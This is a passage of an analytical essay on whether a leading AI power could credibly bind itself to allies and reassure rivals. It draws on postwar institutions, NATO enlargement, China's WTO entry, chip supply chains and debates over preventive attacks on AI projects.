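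In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so checking for military ones would expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear programmes need more specialised facilities, which are easier to tell apart from ordinary industry. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware or giving it a watermark that others can check.

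The United States kept its nuclear weapon designs from most of its allies and they stayed allied, so secrecy alone would not make the postwar comparison useless. But those allies could be fairly sure that the United States had bombs, and of roughly what a bomb could do. An AI leader's allies may not know when it has pulled far enough ahead to stop needing them.

### Promises on behalf of companies

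Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the American government does not own the leading AI companies or decide what they build. Companies and governments may also want different things. For example, some companies would like to put large data centres abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser, even if officials would rather keep them at home.

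Washington can stop a company from serving foreigners, as the June order shows, but it would find it harder to guarantee them service. Anthropic could keep a new model from Britain's AI Security Institute without breaking any American commitment, and any company could raise its prices, withdraw a model or go bankrupt. Congress solved a similar problem with satellites by creating Comsat. An AI agreement could likewise include the companies as parties, as Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would.

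Patell and Guest think private ownership matters less when other countries fear an attack. The US government can buy AI from companies that remain independent, and in 2025 it gave four of them military contracts worth up to $200 million. Foreigners may assume that the companies and the government have close ties in any case. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American power.

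Independent companies could reassure allies a little. Ikenberry thought American power was easier to accept because so many people shared control over it, and a company that refuses to help with an attack would be one more obstacle for a president. But the administration blacklisted Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models, and other companies may be more willing to allow them. A company can also change its leaders or policies, so the type-shift problem applies to it too.

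### Gradual and uneven progress

The case for a large power shift assumes that AI will give one country a sudden and general advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, expects a much slower change. He argues that very capable AI will come from many small steps and will arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions are too complex for intelligence alone to bring quick results. Even where AI helps, people still have to test discoveries and factories have to make the products, which can take years.

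If he is right, no country will suddenly become able to impose its will on all the others. In the payoff model, G would rise from 20 to perhaps 25 or 30 and then go up a little each year. The leader's partners would see the temptation growing and could ask for stronger safeguards before it exceeded C. They could also adapt, since a country that fell behind in AI for designing drugs might still be strong in robotics or manufacturing and could trade one for the other.

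METR's finding of faster progress does not refute this, because much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A model can improve quickly at such tasks while hospitals, armies and factories take years to make use of it. But the finding is a reason not to assume a steady pace. Even gradual progress can be too fast for governments to manage if each small step takes weeks and each new safeguard takes a year.

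### Could AI defeat nuclear weapons?

The main argument for expecting a decisive strategic advantage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They warn that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by revealing where nuclear submarines are hiding, finding all of an enemy's mobile missile launchers or producing weapons nobody has thought of. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, if AI started improving itself rapidly.

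The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A leader could safely attack a nuclear-armed country only if it could destroy all of that country's weapons first or block any that were left. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the other side could spread decoys or hide its submarines in large lakes. An almost perfect missile shield would encourage the other side to smuggle bombs across the border instead.

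Some arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is about 87 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it is still about 18 per cent. The calculation assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. An attack on the system that sends launch orders could disable many weapons at once, but Fearon thinks a country that feared this could isolate the system from outside networks.

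Fearon concludes that even huge economic growth from AI would not let a leader conquer a nuclear-armed state. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but which the United States can't safely invade because of its small nuclear arsenal.

Other papers reach similar conclusions by considering the size of the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it improved too abruptly for other states to keep up and could undermine nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose own AI was slightly behind.

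These are good reasons to doubt that an AI leader could dictate to China or Russia. They are less comforting for most American allies, which have no nuclear weapons, in several cases because the United States pressed them not to build any. Japan, Germany, South Korea and Canada would have to rely on an American promise or on someone else's arsenal. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on the battlefield, since attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground, but a leader can exploit an ally without invading it. It could cut off the models that the ally's hospitals and banks depend on, or demand a share of the ally's industries in return for access, and nuclear weapons are of little use against either.

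### The chips the leader has to buy

Allies have more peaceful ways to make C larger, because the United States cannot yet build the most advanced AI without foreign suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the world market for chips made to other companies' designs (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). South Korea's Samsung was second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent (Su 2026, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, from the same data). AI chips were filling TSMC's most advanced production lines.

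These figures cover all kinds of chips, including simple ones that many factories can make. But TSMC earned 79 per cent of its silicon wafer revenue in the third quarter from its more advanced processes, labelled 7 nanometres and below, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean outlet Inews24.

Other allies control other steps. The Dutch company ASML still has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive material they print on, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these suppliers stopped selling to the United States, its data centres would keep running, but it could not expand them or replace worn-out chips for long. This would quickly hurt a leader that has to keep growing to stay ahead.

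*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has become increasingly explicit about the bargaining power its lead in chipmaking gives it. But the company has commercial reasons to use that power, and sales to American companies such as Nvidia and Apple are a large part of its business.

Taiwan would also take a great risk by cutting off the country it relies on for protection against China. The Netherlands and Japan depend on American protection too, and in 2023 both restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China after the United States pressed them to. So far, Washington has used its allies' position in the chip industry against China more effectively than the allies have used it to restrain Washington.

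In the model, the threat of losing chips would have to raise C from 10 to 200 to offset a G of 200. It might if the suppliers acted together and the United States had no other source. But such leverage can fade, as Britain's did once the Americans found uranium at home. TSMC is now building factories in Arizona, and each one makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan. Allies that want to exchange chips for votes or an escrow therefore have reason to do it soon.

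### If others can catch up

A leader is also less tempted by a lead that won't last. Kritik Bakis describes how a rival could catch up by stealing a model's weights, finding efficient ways to train on older chips, or using distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). If these methods work well, the United States would lead only briefly. If frontier AI depends on specialised hardware, experienced staff and enormous data centres, catching up could take much longer.

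Suppose an AI leader gains 40 for every year it exploits its partners, and loses 100 once they catch up and refuse to work with it. If it expects to lead for two years, exploitation would bring only 80, so it should keep its word. If it expects to lead for five years, exploitation would bring 200, so it should break its word. A leader that expects others to catch up also has Ikenberry's original reason to establish good rules early. The calculation changes if the leader can use its advantage to stop the others from catching up.

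In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the closest parallel to 1945 is a future in which the United States reaches superintelligence, catching up is hard and China is not racing to compete. The United States would then have to persuade uneasy countries to trust its leadership, which the essay says would be far harder than in 1945. Institutions would also bind the leader least in this future, because it would have the most to gain and the least to fear from breaking its promises.

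### Which premises decide the matter

Other countries don't know which of these futures they will get, and that makes the leader's task easier. Suppose a weaker state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then exploit the weaker state. The overall risk of exploitation is 3 per cent. If the weaker state would lose 600 by being exploited, that risk is too high for it to join. If safeguards cut the 30 per cent chance to 10 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 1 per cent, and it would join. Patell and Guest also argue, without using numbers, that modest reassurance may be enough when the danger is uncertain.

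| Premise | If it is true |
|---|---|
| One country gets a sudden, general lead that others cannot match | The analogy fails, because no penalty the partners can impose is as large as the gain |
| AI lets the leader do without foreign chips, bases and markets | The analogy fails even if the lead is moderate, because C is close to zero |
| Models improve faster than governments can negotiate | Binding can still work if a standing body exists before the lead becomes decisive |
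| The most capable models are secret or privately owned | Promises are harder to check and to keep, but allies accepted a good deal of nuclear secrecy |
| Nuclear deterrence survives | Nuclear-armed states stay safe from conquest, while other allies still need a promise |
| Progress is gradual, and the leader keeps buying allied chips | The analogy largely holds |
| Others will probably catch up within a few years | The analogy holds, and the leader has reason to bind itself early |

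At the end of 2026, the strongest evidence against the analogy is the acceleration at Anthropic. The strongest evidence for it is that American companies still cannot get enough advanced chips without TSMC. That dependence may change more slowly than the pace at Anthropic, since a chip factory takes years to build.

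## Would an arrangement that satisfies allies also satisfy a rival?

Allies can threaten to withhold chips from an AI leader, and some proposals would also give them votes. A rival outside the arrangement has neither form of influence. After 1945 the institutions that reassured western Europe about American power alarmed the Soviet Union, which thought the United States was organising Europe against it.

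### Marshall aid and NATO as Moscow saw them

When the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered aid to Europe in June 1947, he did not exclude the Soviet Union. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, came to Paris with about a hundred advisers to discuss the offer with Britain and France. He wanted each country to list its own needs, while the British and French wanted a joint programme that required every government to disclose its resources. On 2 July Molotov refused, warning that such a programme would interfere in countries' internal affairs and divide Europe. Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to the conference that followed, then withdrew after its leaders met Stalin in Moscow.

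Joint planning gave western European governments a say over Marshall Plan aid, but Stalin feared it would tie Poland and Czechoslovakia to the West. In *The Turn Toward Confrontation* (1994), based on Soviet records, Scott Parrish concludes that Stalin was at first willing to consider American aid but came to see the plan as an attempt to loosen his hold on eastern Europe. American officials had expected him to refuse.

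The Soviet government also objected to NATO, protesting in March 1949 that the North Atlantic Treaty was aggressive and aimed at the Soviet Union. In 1954 it offered to consider joining NATO, but the Western governments refused to discuss it. The settlement later that year satisfied France by putting German soldiers under NATO command, but Soviet leaders saw a recent enemy rearming inside a hostile alliance. They founded the Warsaw Pact about a week after West Germany joined NATO.

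Better institutions might not have won Stalin over, since he wanted to control eastern Europe and no order open to those countries would have let him. But of the three aims in Lord Ismay's quip that NATO existed to keep the Soviet Union out, the Americans in, and the Germans down, only the last offered the Soviet Union anything.

### A united Germany in NATO

That aim became important in 1990, when East Germany was collapsing and governments had to decide whether a united Germany could belong to NATO. Ikenberry argues that Western institutions helped Soviet leaders accept its membership. In his account, Soviet leaders saw that these institutions made Western countries less likely to take advantage of the Soviet Union while it reformed, and that a stronger Germany would be less dangerous inside NATO. They therefore gave way sooner, and on terms better for the West, than they otherwise would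 have.

The records of one meeting support him. On 9 February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one inside it with an assurance that NATO would not move "one inch" further east. Gorbachev said American troops could have a restraining effect, and that he did not want Germany to rearm as it had after the Treaty of Versailles. A similar argument had persuaded France in 1954.

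But Gorbachev then spent months resisting German membership of NATO, and proposed among other things that Germany should belong to both alliances. When President George H.W. Bush and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, discussed in February what Moscow might demand over NATO, Bush said, "To hell with that. We prevailed and they didn't." Gorbachev conceded at the end of May that the Germans could choose their own alliance, and settled the main terms with Kohl in July. By then the Soviet economy was failing and East Germans had voted for parties that wanted rapid unification. West Germany also eventually gave the Soviet Union 12 billion marks, largely to move and house its departing troops, and lent it another 3 billion without interest.

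Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to economic decline. Decline explains why Gorbachev had to make concessions, but it explains less well why he did not hold out for longer, since the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and legal rights there as one of the victors of 1945. His remarks to Baker suggest that the prospect of NATO restraining Germany made the concession easier.

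Even so, he did not rely on NATO's internal arrangements. The treaty the Soviet Union signed in September 1990 limited German forces to 370,000, repeated Germany's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany.

### The assurances about enlargement

The treaty did not mention Poland or any other country that might later want to join NATO. In *Not One Inch* (2021), the historian Mary Elise Sarotte describes Baker's words as a tentative offer that Bush dropped within weeks. Gorbachev never got it in writing, and he signed a treaty that extended NATO's protection to the former East Germany. Joshua Shifrinson's *Deal or No Deal?* (2016), however, argues that governments often rely on informal assurances, and that American officials repeatedly led Soviet leaders to think NATO would not expand while privately keeping the option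 open.

In 2014 Gorbachev said that nobody had discussed NATO enlargement beyond Germany in 1990, but also that enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received, so both sides can quote him. Sarotte and Shifrinson disagree more about how much an unwritten assurance should count than about what Baker said. The assurance bound the United States only very weakly, because a later president could ignore it without breaking any agreement.

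In 1997 Russia and NATO set up a joint council that met regularly, where Russia could speak but not veto. In March 1999, less than two weeks after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO, the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Russia objected, and the UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing. The joint council did not stop it, and Russia suspended its participation in the joint council.

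Scholars still argue over how far NATO enlargement caused Russia's later wars. Fear of NATO is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Russia reacted fairly mildly when Finland joined in 2023, which roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. But an alliance that protected Poland against Russia was bound to look somewhat hostile to Moscow.

### What China took from the trade order

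China joined the economic part of the American-led order and stayed out of the rest. It applied to join the trade system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization in December 2001. It cut its average tariff from about 15 per cent to under 10 per cent by 2005 and opened some service industries to foreigners. It also accepted harsher terms than most members. For example, for twelve years other countries could restrict sudden increases in Chinese imports more easily than those from elsewhere.

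In return, China got some protection from American power. Until then, the United States had reviewed every year whether to charge ordinary tariffs on Chinese goods, which gave Congress a regular chance to punish China. The reviews ended when China joined the World Trade Organization. Chinese exports rose from $266 billion in 2001 to over $1.2 trillion in 2007. China could also sue, and in 2020 a panel ruled that tariffs the United States had imposed on it in 2018 broke the rules. The United States appealed, but the appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear the case.

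China never gave up its territorial claims, the Communist Party's monopoly of power, or the party's control of the largest banks and state companies. President Clinton had argued that WTO membership would encourage political freedom in China, but the organization's rules did not require it. China also promised to negotiate entry to a separate agreement on government purchasing, but more than twenty years later it had not joined.

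In October 2022 the United States also limited its side of the bargain by barring sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. When China complained to the WTO, the United States invoked the national security exception and said that no panel could review its decision. The bargain gave China's ordinary exports some protection, but it did not guarantee China access to the technology that the United States considered most important for military strength. So a rival can accept part of an order when both sides profit and neither has to give up much power.

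### "Eternal 1991"

Frontier AI falls on the wrong side of that line. The coalitions described earlier would share it among democracies. Amodei, who advocates such a coalition, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman cite the passage as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry about their security. Many people in Warsaw or Berlin remember 1991 as the end of a threat, but it was also the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up, a fate China's Communist Party has tried to avoid ever since.

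In its official statements, China objects less to the United States being ahead in AI than to the United States shutting others out. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and the United States were hindering efforts to manage AI's risks.

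These statements are partly aimed at countries that American export rules have left out, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than a moment when they will fall decisively behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might even be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy what they can and try to use it better.

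### China's own organisation

Li proposed a world organisation for AI in the same July 2025 speech. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders and reports that the UN secretary-general attended.

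Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day. NATO had promised Georgia in 2008 that it would one day become a member.

The agreement commits the World AI Cooperation Organization to "extensive consultation" and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its objectives also include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. When China first proposed the organisation, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization'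 Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

Ikenberry's theory would suggest something like this from the weaker of two powers, which has the most to gain from rules that apply to everyone. But the organisation cannot restrain the United States unless the United States joins, and none of the aims Xinhua reports would limit China's own AI. For now it looks more like an offer of Chinese leadership to countries outside the American arrangements. The Chinese body attracted more governments than Pax Silica had by August 2026, but not those whose companies make the most advanced chips.

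### Would a rival strike first?

If Chinese leaders came to expect permanent subordination, founding organisations might not satisfy them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with superintelligence could dictate to it, or could lose control of the superintelligence and destroy it. The superpower would therefore do better to disable the rival's project before it is finished. It could begin by spying, then bribe insiders to spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of data centres, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centres.

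"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a situation in which states sabotage any rival's attempt at an AI monopoly. The paper argues that this could keep the peace, since a state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt. It treats a project run by an international consortium as a variant of the monopoly strategy, although most of its criticism is of an American project. Adding allies to an American project would not necessarily make it acceptable to China.

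Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption that motivates a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If rivals believe this too, they have good reason to stop the United States from getting it. They could steal the technology, which would erase the American lead. If American security prevented theft, an attack would look more attractive, and a rival might gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited strike on its data centres. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its designers observed that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, the winner's AI could look like a threat to the existence of "states not allied with the deployer".

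Mazarr and two RAND colleagues reply that such attacks are impractical because neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also of RAND, examined three scenarios in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) and found the probability of war low. They judged an attack somewhat more likely from a country trying to preserve its monopoly on very advanced AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

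The RAND objections are strong when applied to missile attacks but weaker when applied to sabotage. Mueller points out that small or deniable attacks are harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, though such attacks may also do less damage. Leaders can also accept terrible risks when they feel cornered. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over an activity that looks harmless, but note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there.

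### What restraint by allies would change

The RAND study, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four things a state would weigh before attacking: how large a shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands. A coalition of allies could affect all four, and some of these effects could make an attack more likely while others make it less likely.

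A version of the earlier payoff model can show this. Let s be the chance that an attack would stop the leader's project, q the chance that the leader would otherwise exploit the rival, L the rival's loss if it did, and K the expected harm to the rival from attacking, including the risk of a wider war. Attacking is worthwhile for the rival if s × q × L is greater than K. The values used for these variables are invented.

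| Arrangement | s | q | L | K | s × q × L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 50% | 60% | 600 | 150 | 180 | Attack |
| Coalition that restrains it only towards members | 50% | 60% | 800 | 150 | 240 | Attack |
| Coalition that also restrains it towards the rival | 50% | 30% | 800 | 150 | 120 | Hold back |
| Members-only restraint, with data centres in many countries | 25% | 60% | 800 | 250 | 120 | Hold back |

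The loss is larger in the last three rows because allies bring chips, money and researchers, which would extend the American lead. To offset this, the allies would have to lower q below 37.5 per cent. In the bottom row, the rival holds back because an attack would probably fail and would involve several more countries. It fears the coalition as much as before, so this is acquiescence, and the danger would return if it found a better way to attack. Mazarr objects, in effect, that s is much smaller than 50 per cent and K much larger than 150, in which case the rival would hold back in every row.

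Much depends on whether allies would use their influence on the rival's behalf. Mueller thinks a coalition without China might still reassure Beijing if American allies seemed likely to exert a moderating influence. American allies sometimes did so during the Cold War. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The Europeans were protecting their own jobs and gas supplies, but the Soviet Union benefited.

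Other allies have wanted the United States to be tougher on their rivals. Poland has usually pressed for more American forces against Russia. In an AI coalition, Japan would have reasons to want a strong American lead over China, while Germany, which sells a great deal to China, might be more cautious.

Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the allies could get their way with Washington. Britain failed to obtain an exemption for itself from the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos, so Chinese leaders would hardly count on it to restrain Washington for China's sake.

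The terms of the proposed coalitions make a rival harder to satisfy. In MacAskill's plan, the partners' power to block major decisions might be of some use to China, but members would promise to respect China's sovereignty only if it stayed behind them in AI. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union for a similar sacrifice. Katzke and Futerman think China and the United States would both hold back from superintelligence if each were confident that the other would. An agreement among democracies to build it first would not give China that confidence, however fairly the members shared the votes.

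Binding the United States to its allies would do little by itself to make a rival feel safe, and it could make the rival feel less safe by enlarging the lead over it. Gorbachev saw some value in NATO restraining Germany, but he still wanted limits written into a treaty that his own government signed. China would have at least as much reason to want its own agreement with the United States.

Allies could do more about an attack by the leader to keep its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely danger. Japan and South Korea are within range of Chinese missiles and would suffer early in any war. Under notes exchanged with the 1960 security treaty, the United States is supposed to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, except to defend Japan. But a cyberattack on Chinese data centres would not need those bases, and the Japanese government might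 not hear of it until afterwards.
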